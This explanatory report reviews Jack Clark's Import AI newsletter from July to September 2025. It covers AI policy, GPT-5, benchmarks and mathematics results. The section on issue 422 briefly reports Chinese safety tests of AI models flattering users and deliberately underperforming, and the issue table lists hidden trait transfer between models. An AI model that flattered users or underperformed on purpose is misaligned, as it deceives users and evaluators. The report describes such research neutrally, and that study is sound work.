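# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter, July to September 2025

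## What is Import AI, and what did it publish from July to September 2025?

Import AI is Jack Clark's newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first issue came out on 1 August 2016. It opened with a few sentences on generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other), then covered a paper on sexist associations in language software with little more than a joke and a link (Clark, 2016). By 2025 a single story could run to about a thousand words. The newsletter was still running in 2026, when *Import AI 482* led with a test of how well AI can write software for Huawei's chips.

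Clark came to AI as a journalist. On the newsletter's Substack page, he says he covered distributed computer systems for The Register and then neural networks for Bloomberg, and claims to have been the only reporter in the world on either beat. He later became policy director of OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic. A biography from his OpenAI years by the technology publisher O'Reilly also lists BusinessWeek and describes him as already writing Import AI every week, so the newsletter is older than Anthropic. Clark now has a stake in much of what he covers. In *Import AI 420*, Clark (2025) acknowledged this double role by separating "Jack who writes Import AI" from "Jack who is at Anthropic".

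Clark wants the newsletter to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He reasons that a few people know far more about AI than everyone else, and that closing this gap will help societies stay stable while the technology changes them. Some readers outside the big AI companies think highly of the newsletter. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison commented on an interview Clark gave to Politico. He wrote that he tends to ignore this sort of talk about the future from AI companies, but takes Clark more seriously than most because of the newsletter.

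### How an issue is built

In the summer of 2025, each issue had four to seven items, each usually about one paper, model or project. An item opens with a headline and a short teasing line, summarises the work while quoting its authors heavily, and ends with links to the original. Items vary considerably in length. In *Import AI 425*, Clark took only two paragraphs to report that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, had won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. Occasionally an item does not report on outside work. In *Import AI 429*, Clark (2025) used one item to set out a personal view of what AI might do to the economy.

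Of the 59 items from July to September, 54 have a paragraph, usually near the end, headed "Why this matters" (or a slight variation), in which Clark gives an opinion. These opinions can go far beyond the work he reports. In *Import AI 419*, Clark reported that Amazon had put its millionth robot into service and that new routing software had cut the robots' travel time by 10%, then suggested that Amazon was building infrastructure that a superintelligence might one day run.

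The heading doesn't fully separate report from opinion, however, because Clark also makes judgements while summarising, sometimes by leaving things out. In *Import AI 422*, he covered a Shanghai laboratory's safety tests of about 20 language models but declined to discuss the results of two experiments. One was meant to measure honesty under pressure, but it seemed to him to measure mostly flattery of the user. The other was meant to detect models that underperform on purpose, but it seemed to him to measure how well they follow instructions.

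Every issue of the quarter ends with Tech Tales, a very short science fiction story, and a list of what inspired it. In *Import AI 428*, the story is about a parade of computers, and Clark (2025) lists a recent Chinese military parade and the odd look of Google's cooling equipment as inspirations.

### An example: Meta's advertising test

An item from August shows how much of a typical story comes from the paper and how much from Clark. In *Import AI 424*, Clark described Meta's attempt to improve a tool that writes Facebook advertisements. With the tool, which dates from 2023, an advertiser supplies some text and a large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a vast quantity of existing writing) suggests variations on it.

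Meta built the tool by fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat, one of its own models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case rewritten advertisements. Another language model wrote some of the rewrites and human contractors wrote others, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". This training teaches the model to imitate the examples and does not take into account whether anyone would click on them.

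Meta used click data to train the new version, AdLlama. Its researchers first used an archive of past advertisements to train a second model, called a reward model, to link an advertisement's wording to its click rate. They then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The language model wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring text more likely.

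Meta compared the two versions in a ten-week trial on Facebook with nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama drew 6.7% more clicks per view (the click-through rate) than the version trained by imitation. The p-value was 0.0296, which means that if the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. That is slightly below the customary limit of 5%.

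Clark called the results "convincing" and a big deal, arguing that more clicks directly improve customer acquisition for advertisers. For comparison, he imagined McDonald's using the same methods to make a beef patty 6.7% tastier at no extra cost. He concluded more broadly that AI works well, so there will be more of it.

The trial measured clicks rather than sales. It compared the new model with Meta's older one, so the 6.7% figure doesn't show how AI compares with human copywriters. Meta also ran the trial itself, on its own platform and with its own product. Clark raised none of these points. The trial better supports his broader lesson, which requires only that fairly basic techniques can bring a very large business a measurable gain. Such a business will presumably want more of these techniques.

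### Some terms

A few technical terms recur throughout the quarter, including "frontier model" and "open-weight model". A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In mid-2025 Clark mostly meant models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their best systems but keep the parameters private. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the model and modify it. In *Import AI 421*, Clark (2025) considered Kimi K2, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, the most powerful open-weight model at the time and placed it a few months behind the US frontier.

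Once a model's parameters are public, its developer has little control over how people use them. In *Import AI 427*, Clark reported that the security firm ESET had discovered ransomware that prompts gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts for the attack. ESET did not consider the ransomware a serious threat in its current form.

Open weights also make it cheap for outsiders to fine-tune a model. In *Import AI 426*, Clark described how researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai developed a model to help engineers design analog circuits. They started with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and 20 textbooks. The textbooks contained only about 7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while a large model trains on trillions. The researchers used the textbooks to generate questions and answers, which expanded the data to about 113 million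 tokens, and trained the model on those. Its accuracy rose by almost 16 percentage points to 85%.

The Fudan team did this on one server with eight Nvidia chips. Training a family of models from scratch takes far more compute (the computing power used to train or run AI). The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon-H1 models on 4,096 chips. In *Import AI 423*, Clark (2025) estimated that a cluster of that size would cost around $120 million to buy.

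The last of these terms, "benchmark", comes up most often. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models, and at least 11 of the quarter's 59 items introduce one. The startup Column Tax, for instance, assembled 51 sets of taxpayers' details, each with the correct tax return. According to Clark, the best of the four models it tested got about a third of the returns right, or about half if errors of up to $5 were allowed.

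A benchmark score depends on how the answers are marked as well as on the model. Clark gave an example from BALSAM, a benchmark of 78 tasks in Arabic. Its makers first used automatic formulas that compare a model's answer with a reference answer, and a small model, SILMA-9B, scored far above much larger ones. They doubted this result and asked people to judge the answers. SILMA-9B dropped almost to the bottom and OpenAI's GPT-4o came first. The makers then had another language model mark the answers, and its rankings agreed with the human judges better than the formulas had.

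### The quarter's issues

Import AI published eleven issues between 1 July and 30 September 2025. In the same period, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy on AI, and OpenAI released GPT-5, its new leading model. Both events mattered across the AI field, and the table shows when they occurred.

| Date (2025) | Issue | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Issue 419 | Tracking people in crowds; Amazon's robots; AI-generated games; antibody design |
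| 14 July | Issue 420 | Automated security testing; models playing the prisoner's dilemma; research-level mathematics; regulation of AI companies |
| 21 July | Issue 421 | Technical means of halting AI development; legal rights for AI; Kimi K2; why fine-tuned models can turn harmful |
| *23 July* | | *US government releases the AI Action Plan* |
| 28 July | Issue 422 | Chinese safety tests; AI persuasion; gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad; the values of language models |
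| 4 August | Issue 423 | Linking images with text in many languages; tax returns; drone tracking; Falcon-H1; code for Huawei chips |
| *7 August* | | *OpenAI releases GPT-5* |
| 11 August | Issue 424 | Language models and the brain; Meta's advertisements; chatbots and mental illness; Arabic benchmarks; Google DeepMind's Genie 3 |
| 18 August | Issue 425 | Video generation on phones; hidden transfer of traits between models; text adventure games; removing bioweapons data from training |
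| 25 August | Issue 426 | Ivory smuggling; AI-generated games; reasoning in people and models; circuit design; a very small Google model |
| 1 September | Issue 427 | ByteDance's computing clusters; AI-run vending machines; emotional attachment to chatbots; ransomware; Buddhist ideas in AI safety |
| 8 September | Issue 428 | Farm robots; training methods; an AI hacking device in a USB cable; condensed matter physics |
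| 29 September | Issue 429 | AI on professional work tasks; Swiss open-weight models; economics of powerful AI; predicting which startups succeed |

The newsletter skipped two weeks after issue 428. By then, Clark had written that AI was like a black hole that pulls every other issue into itself, and that the newsletter now regularly covered AI rights, legal liability, economics and the ivory trade.

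Neither of the two big events got an item. The four issues that came out between 28 July and 18 August contain no story on the Action Plan and none on the launch of GPT-5, and the later issues did not make up for it. The Action Plan's name appears nowhere in the eleven issues. GPT-5 turns up in three items, each time as one of several models with a score on somebody's benchmark:

- In issue 425, eleven days after the launch, Clark covered a test in which models play 25 old text adventure games. GPT-5 finished five of them with the help of the official hint booklets. Without the hints, no model finished any.
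- In issue 429, Clark reported on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Expert judges rated GPT-5's work as good as or better than a human professional's in 38.8% of cases, which put it second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 47.6%.
- The same issue has an item on VCBench, which asks models to pick out the startup founders who went on to succeed. Of the founders that GPT-5 picked, 59.1% had succeeded, compared with 23.5% for leading venture capitalists.

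Other AI writers chose differently. In *AI #129*, an issue of another weekly newsletter, TheZvi (2025) called GPT-5 the main event of the week and went straight into the differences between the model's versions.

Clark gave no reason for passing over either event. The most likely explanation is perhaps that Clark prefers papers and projects readers may have missed to news they will have seen everywhere. A rule against product launches can't be the reason, because issue 424, the first after GPT-5, has an enthusiastic item on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates explorable worlds. Rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't explain much either, since Clark wrote at length about OpenAI's safety research in July and praised GDPval in September. The four issues have only two small stories about Washington. One is the grant to the Allen Institute, which Clark thought a sensible use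 of public money. The other is a notice for the Horizon Fellowship, which places technical experts in federal agencies and congressional offices. In it, Clark remarked that knowledge of AI in the capital was rising, but not nearly as fast as the technology was improving.

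## What did Clark write about AI policy around the time of the AI Action Plan?

Clark's main pieces on policy that summer came out just before the Action Plan. On 14 July he covered a proposal to regulate AI companies instead of AI models. On 21 July, two days before the White House released the plan, he covered a list of the tools governments would need to halt AI development. Both subjects overlap with the plan in places, although the plan called for less regulation and faster development.

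### What the Action Plan proposed

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a set of recommendations to federal agencies, not a law. In *Winning the AI Race*, Palumbo (2025) counts more than 90 recommendations. They fall under three "pillars": faster innovation, mainly through lighter regulation; more data centres, chip factories and electricity; and a foreign policy of selling American AI to allies while keeping the best chips from rivals.

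The AI Action Plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, test frontier models. CAISI would work with developers to look for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. The White House reasons that because America leads in AI, dangers found in American models will probably soon appear in its adversaries' models. The recommendation would not require companies to hand over models or publish the results. LawAI, a legal think tank, nevertheless welcomed CAISI's role and the plan's support for research into how models work internally.

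On export controls, the White House mostly wanted better enforcement. Agencies would explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure none were in a "country of concern", and intelligence officials would help the Commerce Department watch for diverted shipments. New controls would cover the components of chip-making machines as well as the machines.

The passage on state laws is less clear. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. But the White House also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, without defining the word. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connected the passage with a moratorium on state AI regulation that had recently failed in Congress. It left open whether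 a similar effort by the executive branch would meet as much resistance.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic responded to the plan on the day of its release with a company statement, *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. Clark may well have contributed to it, since his website describes him as Anthropic's head of policy, but it isn't evidence of what he would have written under his own name.

The statement mostly praises the plan. Anthropic liked the faster permits for data centres and power, the role for CAISI, and the continued pilot of a national programme that gives academic researchers access to computing. It had sent the White House its own recommendations in March, in which it predicted AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That prediction partly explains its urgency.

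Anthropic's main regret was that the plan did little about transparency. It wanted the law to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models can do, ideally under a single national standard. If the federal government failed to act, the company would oppose attempts to stop the states from acting, and it considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws "too blunt an instrument".

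Anthropic also objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. The argument depends on the difference between training a model and running one. While a model is writing an answer, the chip must repeatedly fetch large amounts of data from memory, so memory bandwidth (how fast it can fetch that data) limits how much it can do. Huawei's chips can calculate faster than the H20, but Anthropic said no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth, so selling it would give Chinese companies memory bandwidth they couldn't get from domestic chips.

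An item in issue 427 supports the technical part of this argument. Clark described software that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, uses to run language models on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, including H20s. The software separates reading a prompt, which requires a lot of calculation, from writing the answer, which depends on memory, so that each can run on the hardware that suits it. Clark focused on efficiency and did not mention the dispute over the H20.

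### Traces of the plan in the newsletter

The newsletter came closest to export policy in issue 426. The Fudan University team that built the circuit-design model had used Nvidia H200 chips, which Clark pointed out were banned in China. He inferred that the university had either smuggled them in or used them remotely. The location checks the White House proposed could expose a chip smuggled into Shanghai, but they wouldn't stop someone there from using a chip in a permitted country over the internet.

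Clark may have had the Action Plan in mind in two other passages. The plan would limit federal contracts to language-model developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". Five days after its release, Clark wrote that politicians were among those becoming curious about the values of AI systems. In issue 425, he worried that deleting dangerous training data might lead to deleting other data, such as data that some people consider "woke".

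### Regulating companies instead of models

Clark's most personal policy item was about transparency, where Anthropic thought the Action Plan fell short. In issue 420, he summarised *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Dean Ball, one of its two authors, had by then joined the White House, where he helped draft the plan. Clark named neither author, so readers could easily miss the connection.

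Any law on AI has to define what it covers. One option is a compute threshold, which applies the law to every model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. This is fairly easy to check, but the Carnegie authors consider it a poor guide to safety and expect it to catch the wrong targets. The persuasion study that Clark covered two weeks later strengthens their case, because targeted training and prompting increased models' persuasiveness much more than greater size did.

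Another option is to regulate uses, such as hiring or medical advice. The authors object that hospitals and employers may avoid useful systems for fear of breaking the rules. Regulating uses also does little about dangers that appear inside a laboratory before anyone outside has used the model.

The authors would instead regulate the large companies that develop frontier models, mainly to produce information. They want the public and the government to be able to assess the risks before clearly dangerous properties appear, plan for them, and recognise them when they come.

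The law could apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than a set amount of compute and that also spend about $1 billion or more on research and development for the relevant kind of AI. A university that trained one enormous model would be exempt because it wouldn't meet the spending threshold. A drug company with a huge research budget would also be exempt, since little of that money goes to frontier AI.

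Clark wrote this item as "Jack who is at Anthropic". He said he spends his days on the same problem, which is that a tiny number of private companies are building extremely powerful technology and existing regulation doesn't tell the public enough about it. He wanted more thinking of this kind, but he didn't defend the $1 billion figure or discuss objections to the scheme.

Clark's own newsletter contains a serious objection to the Carnegie test. He concluded from the persuasion study that dangerous abilities can spread quickly from frontier models to cheap or free ones, and that the policy community "(including me)" spends a lot of its time on the frontier. The test would completely miss a small company that fine-tunes a free model. In issue 428, Clark added that distributed training, which joins up computers in different places instead of using one large cluster, could let more groups gather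 enough compute to build frontier models, leaving regulators with more companies to find.

The best defence is that dangerous abilities tend to appear at the frontier first, so disclosures from the largest companies give everyone else early warning. The White House used much the same reasoning for testing American models. The argument supports rules meant to produce information, which is what the Carnegie authors wanted. It would be a weak basis for rules meant to prevent misuse, because a warning doesn't stop anyone from using a cheap model.

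### California's version

California adopted a similar combination within three months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the day issue 429 came out. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All of them have duties such as reporting serious safety incidents to the state, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

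California's compute threshold is high. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. Apertus, a Swiss model that Clark covered in issue 429, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold.

SB 53 uses revenue where the Carnegie test uses research spending. A laboratory that spends billions of investors' money but has nothing to sell would meet the Carnegie test but avoid California's heaviest duties. AI companies often spend heavily long before they earn much, so research spending seems the better measure. Revenue is easier to define, though, because nobody has to decide which research counts as frontier AI.

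Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the day of issue 428. Neither that issue nor issue 429 mentions the bill.

### The means to stop AI development

Both the Carnegie paper and SB 53 assume that frontier development will continue. In issue 421, Clark covered a paper about stopping it, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders were about to publish a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Clark mentioned the book to show readers where MIRI stood, then recommended looking at the paper's list of requirements dispassionately.

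Most of the list concerns chips, because frontier models need very large numbers of them and physical objects can be counted. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, gather most of them in a few registered data centres, and inspect both the data centres and the chip factories. They would also monitor AI companies through compulsory reports, auditors inside the companies, protection for whistleblowers and even espionage. Other measures would track important researchers and dangerous kinds of research, and make models hard to steal.

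With all this in place, governments could cut off compute suddenly if a dangerous ability appeared, or write limits into a treaty and check that everyone kept to them. MIRI wanted work to start soon because chips become harder to track as more of them spread around the world.

Some of these tools also appear in the Action Plan, for quite different reasons:

| Subject | MIRI's list | Action Plan |
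|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Track chips with built-in hardware | Explore location checks to enforce export controls |
| Chip-making equipment | Restrict equipment and materials | Extend export controls to components |
| Testing of models | Make government or outside evaluation possible | Have CAISI test models together with developers |
| Open-weight models | Limit the release of powerful ones | Encourage them, and leave the decision to the developer |
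| Purpose | Be able to slow or stop development | Win the race |

Clark wrote that society should have the ability to stop the creation of a superintelligence, which it currently lacks, but he did not call for a halt. This is a modest and reasonable position, since a government can have that ability without planning to use it. He did not discuss the drawbacks. A state able to find and switch off every large cluster would have a great deal of power over its citizens and companies, and MIRI's list includes monitoring researchers' computers and tracking sales of consumer hardware. Two weeks earlier, in issue 419, Clark had warned that AI was making mass surveillance affordable for authoritarian governments.

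Distributed training is a problem here too, and probably a worse one than it is for the Carnegie proposal, because computers scattered across many sites and countries are harder to inspect than a few registered data centres.

Support for preparing in advance grew over the following year. Willison reported that a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* was published on 28 July 2026, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Clark and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This was much of what Clark had found missing in 2025, although "pacing" is milder than halting.

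The research organisation RAND later reached a related conclusion, though it was concerned with American advantage over other countries and MIRI with human survival. Clark reported in *Import AI 473* that RAND advised the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go.

### Public money for research and expertise

Clark's other policy items were short and favourable. He called Abu Dhabi's Falcon-H1 project an example of "sensible funding of AI academia". The government had paid for ample compute, and Clark wrote that in return the team released an unusually detailed paper and models that people could try.

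He made a similar case for the grant to the Allen Institute for AI. The National Science Foundation gave $75 million and Nvidia gave $77 million for a fully open set of AI tools for science. Clark approved because the institute had a good record of releasing models and training data that other researchers could build on. Nvidia provided slightly more than half the money, so the project is only partly an example of public funding.

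Clark supported the Horizon Fellowship because, he recalled, he had met surprisingly knowledgeable people in Washington and then found out that Horizon had placed them there. This evidence is anecdotal, but the fellowship addresses a need that the White House also recognised, since the Action Plan recommends recruiting leading AI researchers into federal agencies.

Clark called the Apertus models "not good" despite their openness and worthy purpose, though he praised the more than 100 pages in which the Swiss universities and research institutes behind them documented their work. The larger model scored 69.6 on MMLU, a widely used test, compared with 87.5 for a Meta model of the same size.

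### Does Clark gain from the rules he favours?

Open tools from the Allen Institute bring no obvious benefit to Anthropic, whose own models are closed, but transparency rules could. A company that already publishes its safety tests has little to change when the law requires everyone to do so, while its competitors may face new costs. Critics call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to suit themselves in this way. The White House made a version of this argument in the Action Plan, quoting Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

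In October 2025, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, responded to an essay by Clark about fear of AI by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. Amodei replied at greater length, pointing out that Anthropic had publicly praised the Action Plan, held a $200 million defence agreement and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1. These facts don't disprove the charge, because a company can praise an administration and still want rules that suit it.

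The thresholds are better evidence of whether such rules keep newcomers out. A startup with little revenue escapes SB 53's heaviest duties, and one with a small research budget would fall outside the Carnegie test, while Anthropic would have to comply with both. The claim that the rules keep newcomers out is therefore weak. Among the large companies, those that already publish safety frameworks do have the least extra work to do. But these include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's closest rivals, so Anthropic's advantage is limited.

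Anthropic has a more obvious commercial interest in export controls, because fewer H20 chips in China would mean less compute for Chinese competitors such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2. The newsletter should be considered separately from the company on this subject, since Clark did not argue for controls on the H20 in any of the quarter's issues.

Clark's disclosure in issue 420 was also incomplete. On 7 July, a week before that issue, Anthropic published its own transparency proposal. Its suggested cut-offs included about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, close to the figure in the Carnegie item. Clark told readers that he worked at Anthropic and cared about the problem, but not that his employer had just proposed a similar solution.

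Even so, this was more than he usually disclosed. Only three of the quarter's 59 items show his connection with Anthropic. The other two are in issue 429, where Clark noted that the author of a blog post "also works at Anthropic" and thanked the company's economist for help with his own piece on the economy. Elsewhere he compared Kimi K2 with Claude, reported on safety research by Anthropic staff and described vending machines at Anthropic's offices, all without mentioning his job.

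Clark helped found the company that makes Claude, but there is little sign that this distorted the results he reported. When a study of the prisoner's dilemma (a game that tests whether players cooperate) found Claude the most forgiving player, Clark warned that the researchers had used quite basic models. GDPval, which ranked Claude first, was a rival company's benchmark, and its judges did not know which work was done by AI. But someone who read only Clark's item on GDPval would not learn of his connection to Claude's maker.

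## What did the newsletter report about GPT-5, model capabilities and computing power?

OpenAI's GPT-5 was a set of models with a router that sent each ChatGPT request to either a quick model or a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-5 had a mixed reception. It did well on benchmarks, but many people had expected a bigger improvement. The router also malfunctioned on the first day, so some users got worse answers. OpenAI also withdrew older models that some users were fond of, but soon brought one of them, GPT-4o, back for paying customers.

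Some commentators concluded that AI progress was slowing. Clark did not discuss this claim in August, but much of his coverage that summer is relevant to it.

### GPT-5 on other people's benchmarks

GPT-5 came out slightly ahead in TextQuests, a test of old text adventure games that Clark covered in issue 425. With hints, it finished five games, while Claude Opus 4.1 finished four and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, finished three. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the test from games such as Zork, in which the player types commands and reads what happens next. Finishing a game can take a hundred correct decisions in a row, and the models mostly failed because they lost track of what they had already done. Clark expected scores to rise as models got better at using their memory. The games are decades old and solutions are easy to find online, so the models may well have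 seen some of those solutions during training. If so, it didn't help much, since no model finished a game without hints.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, better shows how far GPT-5 had advanced. GPT-5 matched or beat human professionals in 38.8% of cases, up from the 34.1% that Clark gave for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. The 1,320 tasks came from professionals with over 14 years of experience on average, and most required a finished product such as a spreadsheet, diagram or slides.

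Clark cared much more about the overall level of the scores than about GPT-5. He asked readers to picture him in the middle of Washington with a giant all-caps sign warning that AI companies were testing their systems on jobs from across the economy and the systems were already very good at them. He also repeated OpenAI's estimate that models complete the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts.

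That estimate needs qualifying because even the best model did worse than the human more than half of the time, so an expert has to spend time checking its work. The benchmark paper, Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval*, therefore also analyses the savings when a person oversees the model. A task that comes with all its files and instructions is also easier to automate than a whole job, where much of the effort goes into finding out what needs doing.

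GPT-5's result on VCBench, the test of picking successful startup founders, is less impressive than it first appears. The 59.1% that Clark reported is the model's precision, meaning the share of its picks that were right. A model can achieve high precision by making only a few very safe picks. The researchers therefore also calculated an F0.5 score, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of all the successful founders that the model found:

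F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

GPT-5 scored 16.2% on this measure, which implies that it found only about 4% of the successful founders. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had much lower precision (31.8%) but a better F0.5 score (18.4%). Clark gave both sets of figures without explaining the difference. Both models did better than the venture capitalists, so his conclusion that language models can find patterns in messy data seems fair.

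### Why did GPT-5 get no item of its own?

On 5 August, two days before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. Clark gave neither release an item in issue 424. This is further evidence against rivalry as the explanation, because if Clark had wanted to deny OpenAI publicity, he would probably still have covered his own company's new model.

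Timing probably played a part, though this is an inference. Import AI depends heavily on research papers, and researchers need time to test a new model. Issue 428, published a month after GPT-5 launched, covered a physics benchmark of 520 questions. The best models Clark listed were Grok 4 at 28.8%, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was not among them, presumably because the researchers had finished testing before it was available.

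The new systems that Clark did cover also gave him more to discuss than a better chatbot would have. Kimi K2 was relevant to competition between the United States and China, and Genie 3 was a fairly new kind of system. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, Clark was mainly interested that they had used general-purpose models for work that had previously required specialised ones.

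In issue 429, Clark finally responded to talk of a slowdown, under a headline calling people who denied continuing progress "deluded". The item summarised a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, a colleague at Anthropic, who argued that people see AI make mistakes at programming or design and conclude that it will never do these things well, although a few years earlier it could hardly do them at all. Based on past trends, Schrittwieser expected 2026 to be a pivotal year for the use of AI across the economy.

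The word "deluded" was too strong in September 2025, because trends can end and sceptics could reasonably point to GPT-5's small gain over o3 on GDPval. But later results in mathematics strongly support Clark's view.

### Mathematics

In issue 420, Clark covered FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch had launched the original FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved 2% of it. A month later o3 reached 25%, so Epoch asked professors and postdoctoral researchers for much harder problems. By July 2025, AI models had collectively solved only three of the new problems. They relied on correct but unjustified simplifying assumptions, which worked because FrontierMath scores depend only on the final answer.

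Within 15 months, a model had solved all of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* gives the first score for GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more compute. The scores from June 2026 onwards are Epoch's own, collected in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Date of test | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% | Original |
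| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 19.5% | Corrected |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 39.0% | Corrected |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 95.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | Corrected |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 78.0% | Corrected |

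The benchmark has two versions because the original contained many errors. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections raised GPT-5 Pro's score by six or seven points, so they explain only a small part of the rise.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems on which Epoch originally tested models, along with their solutions. There is little sign that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Anthropic had no such access and still reached 95%.

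Clark wrote in issue 420 that benchmark designers were approaching the limit of human knowledge and that soon only a handful of people would be able to judge a model's answers. He was right about the limit. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced Epoch's next test, which consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Finding qualified judges turned out to be less of an obstacle, because Epoch uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to make sure that the Lean version of a problem matches the original.

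In issue 422, Clark reported that Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, DeepMind had won silver with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. This time it used a version of its general Gemini model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the human contestants' time limit. OpenAI also reported a gold-medal score, although the organisers had not marked its answers.

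In July 2024, Clark predicted that an AI system would "beat all humans" at the Olympiad and take the top score by July 2026. The best humans scored 42 in 2025, so he wrote that the prediction hadn't come true yet but was much closer.

Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42 too, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Clark was therefore right about the top score but wrong about beating everyone. His forecast was very hard to meet in full, because 42 is the maximum score and a single perfect human paper is enough for a tie. Five contestants had perfect papers in 2025.

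### Kimi K2 and the gap between open and closed models

Kimi K2, the open-weight model that Clark covered in issue 421, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. This "mixture-of-experts" design divides a model into many parts and activates a few at a time, so a very large model needs less computing power to run.

Clark paid most attention to K2's score on SWE-bench Verified, where models have to fix real bugs in open-source software. K2 scored 65.8, against 72.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 54.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On a set of hard science questions, K2 and Claude were about level, with scores of 75.1 and 74.9. Clark also quoted developers who liked using K2, and considered their impressions more important than the benchmarks. His verdict, "a few months behind the US frontier", was an informal judgement.

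It has held up fairly well as a measure of time. LLM Reference lists a Tier 4 score of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and K2's successor Kimi K3 reached 39.0% in July, although it was tested on the corrected problems. On that benchmark, the open-weight model was about three months behind. But when progress is fast, models three months apart can differ greatly in ability. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol was 61 points ahead of Kimi K3.

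### Generated worlds

Clark was most enthusiastic about world models, which generate a scene that the user can move around in and that responds to the controls. In issue 419, he tried two games made with Mirage, from the startup Dynamics Lab, and found them "extremely janky". When he turned the camera, the world behind the character quickly became inconsistent, and typing requests for changes hardly worked. He still expected such games to be fun within a year and predicted he would be playing them regularly in 2027.

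A month later, DeepMind announced Genie 3. Genie 2 had produced worlds at 360p that lasted 10 to 20 seconds. After only about seven months of further work, Genie 3 produced worlds at 720p that stayed consistent for a few minutes. Clark compared Genie 3 to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and thought world models were probably "a few months away" from going mainstream.

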